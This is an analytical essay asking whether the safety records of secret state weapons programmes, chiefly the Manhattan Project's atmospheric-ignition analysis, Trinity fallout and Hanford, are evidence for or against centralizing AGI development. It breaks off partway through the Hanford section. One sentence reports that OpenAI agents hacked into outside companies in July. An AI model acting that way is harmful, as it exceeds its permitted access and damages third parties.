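# Safety records of secret state weapons programmes as evidence about centralizing AGI development

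## What is the argument about state secrecy and AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive work. At the end of 2026, competing private companies lead the effort to build it, and some politicians and commentators want a government to take over that work or at least steer it. The fullest version of this idea is a centralized project, in which one state-directed effort, run by one country or a group of allies, replaces several competing developers. No government is known to have run such a project for AI, so people on both sides of the debate argue from history, mostly that of secret state programmes. These are government-funded weapons efforts whose existence, sites or hazards officials hid from the public.

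Most of the evidence comes from three of these programmes. The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its final cost at about $2 billion, five times the first estimate, and its peak workforce at around 125,000, most of whom did not know what the work was for.

The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the scientific work of the Soviet bomb project under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. The project tested its first bomb in August 1949, using plutonium from a closed complex in the southern Urals now known as Mayak.

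The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

### The dispute since 2024

The current round of this argument began in November 2024, when the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission voted unanimously for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" an AGI capability.

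The Commission's proposal is more modest than the Manhattan Project name suggests. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the goods they need. DX is the highest priority grade in the Pentagon's purchasing system, and suppliers must fill DX orders first. The recommendation borrows the Manhattan Project's funding, priority and urgency, but it contains nothing about secrecy or state ownership, and neither request concerns safety.

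It is unclear whether the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still wants an AGI programme. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's AI industry, from chips to model weights. A short news summary, UDN's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), mentions data protection, semiconductor production and Taiwan's resilience from among the 30 recommendations. It doesn't mention an AGI programme, but that is weak evidence that the commissioners dropped the idea, since the summary gives only a few examples.

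In 2026 the debate moved from contracts to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and administration officials reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about federal shares or profit-sharing. In June, Adam Thierer attacked both ideas in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships) because he thinks officials would end up choosing which firms and technical solutions to support, a choice he wants left to the market. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. He warns of harm to competition, innovation, speech and freedom. These dangers are serious, but they differ from a contaminated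 river or an escaped pathogen, and evidence about one kind does little to settle the other.

The idea of federal stakes in AI companies still kept coming up. Masnick writes in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) that President Trump planned to meet AI company bosses in July to discuss a federal financial stake, and that later reports said OpenAI was discussing a 5% share. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, adds that Trump later floated a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. He also cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed putting pressure on Nvidia's board by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

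Writing from the left on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. Many readers took this for a bailout proposal, and three days later Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies and give their owners nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty. He also complains that almost nobody outside the laboratories can see what goes on inside them, and he treats this secrecy as a fault of the private companies and a reason to take them over. But the Manhattan Project was a secret state programme, and it gives little reason to expect that nationalization would bring more openness.

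Official steps up to early December 2026 do not amount to a state-run laboratory. After OpenAI agents hacked into outside companies in July, the leading developers signed a White House accord under which, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), each agreed to embed third-party evaluators. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Although an intelligence chief leads it, the task Trump gave it was to reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, coordinates law enforcement, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

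On 3 December, administration officials and six signatories of the accord agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and an independent board committee on compliance is to meet for the first time by 31 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes work there on chip export controls, incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. All of these measures leave the companies private and competing.

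The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence against a state AGI project than it would be against a new space agency. Wellerstein points out that nobody called publicly for an American atomic bomb, because the security staff would have silenced anyone who did. Well-connected insiders lobbied for it in private. An AGI project would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers on a scale that outsiders would probably notice, although wartime officials hid a workforce the size of a city from most of Congress.

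### The inference, and the premise it tends to lack

The historical argument has the same shape whichever way it comes out:

1. Secret state programmes are the nearest precedent for a centralized AGI project.
2. Those programmes had a good safety record, or a bad one.
3. Whatever caused that record would also act on an AGI project.
4. Therefore centralizing AGI development would lower the risk, or raise it.

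The most open disagreement is about which precedent to use. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, say that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology than a single weapon, and they propose the Apollo programme as the model. Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as another possible model.

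Projects such as Apollo and the Human Genome Project may well be better models for organising research, but they are weaker evidence about safety. Apollo's worst dangers fell on astronauts who had volunteered, and sequencing a genome endangers hardly anyone. In the weapons programmes, states handled something that could hurt large numbers of people who had never agreed to the risk. That is a reason to treat those programmes as the nearest precedent for safety, even though a plutonium reactor has little in common with a data centre.

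The record covers only three programmes in two countries, all from wartime or the Cold War. The cases are not independent, since Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project deeply. The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship throughout, so it is hard to say how much of what happened in the Urals came from the secrecy of a weapons programme and how much from how Stalin's government ordinarily worked.

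The argument is also missing a premise. Its conclusion compares the risk under a state programme with the risk under competing companies, but its historical claim covers only state programmes. Even if their safety record is dreadful, competing developers might do worse with hazards of the same size. If the record is rather good, private industry might still have done as well while restricting everyone's liberty less. An argument from the weapons programmes therefore also needs evidence on how competing civilian firms have handled comparable dangers, which speakers on both sides regularly leave out.

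### Four features under one name

The phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI" causes the most confusion in the claim about causes, because people use it to mean at least four different things.

Secrecy is the concealment of the work, its sites or its hazards. In the Manhattan Project, it limited who could object. Vannevar Bush, who administered wartime science, told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the budget before an appropriations committee, and the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Members of Congress who tried to audit the project were rebuked, until a small group of them learned enough to approve the later requests and keep their colleagues quiet. Secret programmes also usually compartmentalize information, giving workers only what they need for their own tasks, so the person who could spot a hazard may never see the relevant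 part of the plant. The argument for secrecy is that it keeps dangerous knowledge from enemies, but on Wellerstein's account the wartime secrecy shut out Congress and the public without preventing Stalin from learning about the project.

State ownership means that the state holds the assets and gives the orders. This could make a project safer or less safe. A government need not please investors and can wait, but a government that runs the project has no regulator above it, so it regulates itself, judging the safety of its own hazardous work. Ownership also comes in degrees. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on industrial contractors, and the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge took around 80% of the money, against 4% for the scientists' laboratory at Los Alamos. Today the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies with federal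 equity deals, and 15 of those deals have fully closed. These firms are not secret weapons programmes. A federal shareholder may change where the profits go without making a laboratory more or less careful.

The absence of domestic competitors is the feature with the clearest safety rationale. Race pressure is the incentive to accept more risk because a rival may build AGI first, and a single national project removes the rivals at home. The Commission's 2024 plan lacks this feature because it would give contracts to several leading companies, paying them to race faster.

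Merging AGI projects at home would not remove the pressure to race a foreign rival. In the Manhattan Project, a belief about a rival was enough to create urgency, which continued after the belief had faded. American work began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never committed the resources for a real production programme. By the time the German threat hardly mattered, the planners had turned their attention to Japan. Wellerstein describes how an intended deterrent became, mostly without debate, a weapon that its makers assumed they would use.

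Real and proposed programmes combine the four features in quite different ways.

| Programme or proposal | Secret? | Who owns or runs it? | Domestic competitors? | Foreign rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | The Army, with contractors and universities | None | Germany, as officials feared |
| Apollo | No | A civilian federal agency | None | Soviet Union |
| AGI programme proposed in 2024 | Not specified | Private companies under contract | Several | China |
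| Genesis Mission | No | Universities, national laboratories and firms, with federal money | Hundreds of separate projects | Global technological competition |
| Half-ownership of AI companies | Not specified | The state and private shareholders | Several | Not specified |

People now use the name "Manhattan Project" loosely. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science, is a large federal grant competition, yet American officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy publicly chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, with universities leading 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit bodies four. AI developers have pledged $2.4 billion worth of computing power, according to Townhall.

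Apollo is the more useful comparison because, like the Manhattan Project, it was a government undertaking in a race and took roughly 0.4% of American output a year (about $100 billion a year today, on Chessen and Martell's figures), but it was public and under civilian leadership. If Apollo's managers took fewer chances with other people's lives, openness may explain it, but so may the fact that rockets do not leak plutonium.

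### What counts as a safety record

Because accident counts alone are misleading, a fair record of a programme's safety has to cover the risks that the people in charge knowingly took, the accidents that happened, the harm to outsiders, how honest officials were afterwards, and what anyone corrected.

Risks that a programme knowingly took must be counted separately from outcomes, because a dangerous decision can turn out well by luck. A team that accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster will avoid disaster ninety-nine times in a hundred, and in those cases its accident log will not show the risk. Judging the decision therefore requires knowing what odds the decision-makers believed in when they went ahead, how they arrived at them, and who else had a say. A related failure is not working out the odds at all. Wellerstein writes that only a handful of people considered the long-term consequences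 of the atomic bomb during the war, and only in a rudimentary way, because haste and secrecy left no room for more.

Accidents (explosions, unplanned releases, laboratory infections) should be compared as rates, per worker or per unit of output, because a large programme will have more of them than a small one. For secret plants, these rates are often impossible to calculate. Harm to outsiders overlaps with accidents but is a wider category, since operators can also injure a town through routine, planned discharges. The important part of it is imposed harm, meaning injury to workers or neighbours who were not told of the risk and could not refuse it. Even if a test pilot and a family drinking from a contaminated river run the same numerical risk, most people would judge the two cases very differently.

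Honesty is hard to apply as a criterion because a secret programme seems bound to fail it by definition, which would bias the comparison. A safety record should therefore include cases where officials told farmers that their milk was safe when they knew otherwise, but not cases where they withheld a bomb's design, since that is the secret the programme exists to protect. The correction criterion covers whether managers then changed the process, moved people or compensated them, how long they took, and whether the push came from inside the programme or only after outsiders found out.

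The evidence on all five is biased towards safety, because the officials who hid the hazards also kept the files. Twenty years without a reported accident is decent evidence of care in an industry with outside inspectors, but in a closed city it may only show that nobody was allowed to write anything down. The known accidents in secret programmes are therefore a minimum, and an apparently clean record is weaker evidence of safety than the same record would be in an open programme.

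### Two catastrophes

These records can answer only part of the question, because people who fear AGI fear two different catastrophes. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and cannot be stopped. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of this outcome for systems that improve themselves without constraint, in remarks reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to take lasting control over everyone else, and here the danger may come from AI that works flawlessly.

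Accident records are mainly evidence about loss of control. They show whether people under pressure contained a process that could escape their control, heeded warnings and stopped when they should have. They provide almost no evidence about whether a government would use a working weapon against its own citizens, so a secret programme with no accidents could still be a frightening precedent on this count. The relevant history for that question is about accountability, such as how fewer than a dozen people set wartime bomb policy and how Congress was excluded from the budget.

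Reducing one of these two risks can also increase the other. Merging the laboratories might make loss of control less likely, because a lone project can slow down without a domestic rival overtaking it, but it might also give whoever directs that project unmatched power. Chessen and Martell say that secretive, centralized AGI development would concentrate power in the hands of the few. Ackerman would answer that a few company owners already hold that power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicts that the companies' race will end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and it proposes a remedy that differs from a Manhattan Project in nearly every way. Governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

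## Did the Manhattan Project handle the risk of igniting the atmosphere well?

While designing the first atomic bomb, Manhattan Project physicists realised that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air, which might spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Physicists now understand well why this cannot happen. In 1942, however, nobody had measured the most important number in the calculation, and the physicists were working in secret during a war. The episode is the best-documented case of leaders in a secret state programme weighing a chance, however small, that their own work would kill everyone.

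### From Berkeley to Trinity

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion joins light nuclei, which takes enormous heat. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss whether a fission explosion could ignite deuterium (heavy hydrogen) to make a far larger bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the sun.

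In a 1991 interview, which John Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, form other elements and release a lot of energy, which might set off more collisions. Oppenheimer thought this a "terrible possibility" and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for plutonium.

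Oppenheimer went by train to see Compton at his holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) and Bethe both date the trip to the summer of 1942. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) dates it to July 1943, but 1942 is more likely because Oppenheimer had written his summary of the Berkeley meeting by 20 August 1942.

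While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe recalled that this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer soon after his return. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains that the runaway reaction had only seemed possible because Teller was using very conservative assumptions. At Los Alamos, Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski to study more thoroughly.

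The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself was worried that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped to design the part that started the chain reaction. When the bomb went off, the white flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, a chemist and senior administrator of wartime science, had expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited. His brief fright is little evidence of how likely anyone had judged ignition to be, but it does show that people in charge still had the possibility in mind.

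The full written analysis is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. The project did some of the work before the Trinity test in July 1945. Bethe's check came three years before the test, he insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" by then, and there are references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. But the 1946 report is the earliest complete argument that outsiders can examine, so they can't easily tell how much of it existed on the morning of the test. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, though, and had a reason to make the earlier test look worse.

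### How the calculation works

A fire spreads if each newly heated region releases energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to a parcel of extremely hot air by comparing how much energy fusion would add each second with how much would escape.

The three physicists began with nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and releases more energy than oxygen when its nuclei break up and rearrange. The most energetic likely reaction between two nitrogen-14 nuclei produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The physicists treated every reaction as if it released this much. They also considered nitrogen reacting with hydrogen, which is scarce in air but would be more plentiful if a bomb raised clouds of steam over the ocean, and concluded that this reaction could not add significantly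 to the danger.

The next ingredient was how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and here there were no measurements at all. The report's stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever there was doubt, so the authors treated the nuclei as solid balls that fuse whenever they touch. This gives a target area, or cross section, of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the sum they applied this figure at every energy. In another they let the rate fall at low energies, because two positively charged nuclei repel each other and slow ones seldom get close enough to react. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is then

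$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\, N \,\langle \sigma v \rangle \, Q$$

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the relative speed of the two nuclei, the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas, and Q is 17.7 MeV. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With a constant cross section, G comes to about 420,000 times the square root of the temperature, in MeV per second, if the temperature is also expressed in MeV. One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

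The losses come from the electrons. At these temperatures air is a mix of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The fast fragments from fusion share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Cold air is transparent enough to these X-rays that their energy leaves the hot region for good. So for each temperature of the nuclei, the authors found the lower electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and used it to calculate the loss, L.

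The "safety factor" is L, the rate at which the hot air loses energy, divided by G, the rate at which it gains energy from fusion. Above 1, the air cools and the burning dies out, while below 1 the burning could sustain itself. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this the one disquieting feature of the result. A 60% margin is thin when the whole planet is at stake, although it applies at the worst possible temperature and rests on a deliberately overestimated reaction rate.

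No bomb could get the air anywhere near that temperature. The hot region also has to be large enough for the alpha particles to deposit their energy inside it, and the report puts the necessary radius at 57 metres. Heating a ball of air that size to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, and the report estimates that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. If the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen instead, the fragments would stop sooner and a ball about 7 metres in radius would be large enough, but each reaction would release less energy and the safety factor would be higher.

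The burning air would also lose energy faster as the fireball grew, because light on its way out would collide with hot electrons and take away some of their energy (inverse Compton scattering). "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left this effect out of its safety factor of 1.6 and used it as an extra argument that any burning would stop within a fairly short distance.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed for the distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". It added that even a burn that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. It called more work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The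 project's own technical history, compiled by David Hawkins in 1947, left out these doubts and described ignition as an impossibility "assured" by science and common sense.

In the 1950s, according to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements and used it to fuse nitrogen with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. Fusion was less likely than the solid-ball assumption implied. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the reaction rate, so its true value was above 1.6 at every temperature. The fireball of a real bomb also heats the air to only a few million degrees, and the danger point is tens of thousands of times hotter.

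Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. This compartmentalization could have been dangerous, because an experimenter who doesn't know the stakes may dismiss an odd reading. It may also have helped a little, since Zucker had no reason to hope for a low number.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published a much fuller analysis, which ruled out a self-sustaining detonation in the earth's air or oceans. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains.

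### Three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck published the most famous number about the risk of igniting the atmosphere in a 1959 article for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after talking to Compton. The number does not appear in LA-602. According to the passage of Buck's article reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly less. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter, but this looks like a slip because Buck's wording supports the larger figure.

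There are good reasons to doubt that anyone used either number. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir *Atomic Quest* almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. On Wiescher and Langanke's reading of the memoir, Compton and Oppenheimer decided at the lake that further experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway would not happen. The project did not meet this different and in some ways stricter standard before Trinity, because the relevant measurements had to wait for the Oak Ridge accelerator.

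Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's 1942 calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If that is right, Compton had little basis for knowing that the calculated probability was just below his limit.

The calculation also could not have produced such a figure. It compares two rates and gives a ratio, such as 1.6, which arithmetic cannot turn into a chance of three in a million. Somebody could have held that figure as a personal estimate of the odds that the physicists had missed something, but nobody could have "calculated" it in the way Buck describes. Her version is weakly supported as history, but it has become such a model of responsible risk-taking that AI researchers have named a proposed estimate of loss-of-control risk the "Compton constant". Compton's remark that it would be "better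 to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity seems more solid. It also appears in the memoir, and would mean that at least one leader was willing in principle to lose the race.

In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air and the sea, and he cited Buck's figure of three in a million as if it were an official result. Bethe answered in the same journal that there had never been such a probability, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe also opposed nuclear war, but he thought there were already many good reasons to oppose it and no need to add a false one. Dudley accepted some of the criticism, then raised new possibilities, and the editor closed the exchange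 by siding with Bethe.

The government also asked Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to reassess the risk. Inside Science reports that Batzel replied that extremely conservative calculations ruled out a chain reaction in the air or sea, even for bombs with unrealistically high yields. His letter was classified, so it can't have done much to reassure the public.

Dudley may not have been able to read LA-602 when he wrote. Ball says that the report remained classified until 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke say that it was declassified in 1979. The released copy is stamped "verified unclassified", which officials would put on a document that had already been declassified. The report was therefore probably declassified in 1973 and checked again in 1979, though this is only an inference from the stamp. Either way, Buck's readers in 1959 could not compare her number with the physics.

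### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's reply to Dudley is correct about the physics, but it skips a question that anyone should have asked before the test. A proof that something is impossible is only as good as the proof, and in 1945 the proof was new and without experimental support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let s be the chance that the safety argument is sound, p the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and q the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. Then

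$$\text{total risk} = s\,p + (1 - s)\,q$$

The probability of disaster given in a safety report assumes that the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. This correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are vast.

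One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may do better.

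The formula also shows how demanding Buck's limit of three in a million would have been. If the Los Alamos argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, the total risk would stay under the limit only if the chance of catastrophe given an unsound argument were below 0.3%. Estimating that chance takes judgement about what sort of mistake the physicists could have made, because the calculation doesn't provide it.

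Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into those of theory, modelling and calculation. LA-602 holds up well on theory, because the repulsion between charged nuclei was among the best understood things in physics. It is also well protected against slips in calculation. A misplaced factor of two could have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 100 billion degrees, but it would have made no difference at the temperatures a bomb can reach, or to the shortage of energy for heating the air. Ignition would also have required several obstacles to fail, which adds protection even though the arguments for them were not fully independent, since they shared authors and much of the same theory.

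The weak point was the model, especially any process it left out. The physicists could exaggerate the rate of a known reaction to be safe, but they could not do this for one they had not thought of. They acknowledged this gap when they mentioned a "less simple mode of burning". Wiescher and Langanke point out that they did miss one process, in which neutrons from the fission explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This could not ignite the atmosphere, but weapons tests had roughly doubled its share of carbon-14 by the 1960s.

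### Who checked the sums

The project handled the technical question rather well, and its reasoning was good by the standards of its time. Teller raised the danger within the first months of serious bomb theory, Oppenheimer took it to his superior instead of suppressing it, and one of the best nuclear physicists alive examined it at once. Ord thinks that some scientific teams would have dismissed the concern. The planet's survival adds little to the evidence, because nobody would have been left to record the other outcome.

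The arrangements for handling the risk were poor, and Ord's criticism of them is persuasive. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, the scientists were open to motivated thinking because they wanted their country to have the bomb, and a handful of people in one country arguably should not have decided for everyone else whether their checking was good enough. Very few people were involved. Teller, who raised the problem, Bethe, who dismissed it, and Konopinski, who studied it in detail, had all attended the same Berkeley meeting, and two of the three signed the final report. If Compton really never saw the calculations, the only senior official known to have considered stopping the project had to take his subordinates' word. None of these accounts describes anyone taking the question to the president or to Congress. Either Compton set the acceptable level of risk by himself or nobody did,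 depending on whether one believes Buck or Bethe.

Secrecy explains only part of this. The project already had hundreds of cleared physicists, and Oppenheimer could have asked a few who had not been at Berkeley to try to break the argument and write down what they found. He could also have shown Compton the calculations. These steps would have taken a few people a few weeks and revealed nothing to Germany. Secrecy did, however, prevent anyone the project had not chosen from raising an objection.

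The physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize winner, raised that kind of objection soon after the public learned of the bomb. In early 1946, before a planned underwater test, he wrote to Bethe that an explosion might ignite the water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said the case for taking even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He feared a public backlash against science if people later discovered how weak it was. Los Alamos forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. In March Bethe published an article on whether air or water could explode, and the full LA-602 report followed that year. No document shows that Bridgman prompted the report, and the physicists had more time in peacetime. Still, outsiders can now read two complete analyses from that year of partial openness and none from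 the three years of secrecy before it.

However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared LA-602 with the published safety review of an American particle collider in a 2008 post, which the forum LessWrong later reran as *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. He thought the secret report was more honest because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were writing for other physicists and could admit to a distant possibility of disaster, whereas scientists who admit any doubt in public may lose their funding. Advocates of full openness in dangerous research should take this advantage of secrecy seriously. But the weapons scientists may have been frank because their funding was safe, not because their report was secret. An honest assessment is also of limited use if the only people who can read it have already decided to go ahead.

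Neither the United States nor Germany could have removed the danger on its own, however well it reviewed the risk. As Ord notes, if Teller had been right, a secret German test could have burned the atmosphere just as well as an American one. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on indefinitely and got no definite answer, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect. Germany gave up on a bomb for practical reasons, so the exchange hardly mattered.

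### Castle Bravo and the Trinity fallout

Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, shows how badly the same laboratory could miscalculate. The Los Alamos scientists assumed that only the lithium-6 in the bomb's lithium fuel would contribute to the explosion, and predicted a yield of 5 megatons. In Ord's account, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, more than 1,000 times that of Hiroshima. It remains the largest American nuclear explosion. Ord mentions a "minor international incident", which understates the harm. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and made the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat ill, one of whom died that September.

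Ord treats Bravo as a reason to be less confident in the wartime ignition calculations, since the scientists of 1954 had spent longer on their problem and knew far more about fusion. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the error at Bravo was a missing reaction, which could also have invalidated LA-602. But the Bravo scientists wanted the most accurate yield estimate they could get, and it could be wrong in either direction. The wartime scientists wanted an upper limit on the danger, so they deliberately exaggerated it, and still found a large shortfall of energy at any temperature a bomb could produce. A threefold error would not have closed that gap. Bravo showed that a best estimate is a bad basis for deciding how far away people need to be, and the test's planners seem to have relied on one.

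The Trinity test is a worse mark against the project because the physicists had foreseen the danger. In June 1945 Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two scientists at Los Alamos, warned that radioactive dust from the explosion could be a hazard downwind. The Army sent out teams with radiation meters and kept soldiers and vehicles ready to evacuate people, but it told residents nothing. After the test, dust settled on ranch land to the northeast, and some of the highest readings were about 20 miles from the bomb, in an area where families lived. The Army evacuated none of them. In a press release, it blamed the flash and noise on an exploding ammunition store.

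Five days after the Trinity test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, reported to Groves that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard over a band about 90 miles long and 30 miles wide. He advised that any future test site should have no inhabitants within 150 miles. The managers did not tell the people who had breathed the dust and drunk rainwater from their roofs. The project imposed harm on these people and gave a false explanation that went beyond protecting the bomb's design. Congress did not extend federal radiation compensation to New Mexico's downwinders until 2025.

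The same few men handled the risks of atmospheric ignition and fallout, in the same months and under the same secrecy and race pressure. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed them and their families and ended any chance of winning the war, and they could guard against it without disclosing anything. Fallout mostly threatened ranchers they had never met, and a warning might have given away the secret. So the ignition episode is an encouraging precedent for dangers that the people in charge share, but a poor guide to how they will treat dangers that fall on others.

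## Why did Hanford contaminate its neighbours?

The plutonium in the Trinity bomb came from Hanford, a secret factory on the Columbia River in Washington State. General Groves chose the site in 1942 because it had cooling water, electricity and few people nearby. Trinity's fallout came from a single test, but Hanford's ordinary work released radioactive material for more than 25 years, over farms and into a river where people fished.

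### From the stack to the thyroid

In Hanford's reactors, neutrons turned a small part of the uranium fuel into plutonium and left behind highly radioactive by-products, including iodine-131. Workers let the spent fuel cool, dissolved it in nitric acid and separated out the plutonium. Most of the by-products stayed in the liquid, but much of the iodine escaped as a gas through a 200-foot stack.

The amount of iodine depended mainly on how long the fuel had cooled. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the fraction left after t days is

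$$2^{-t/8}$$

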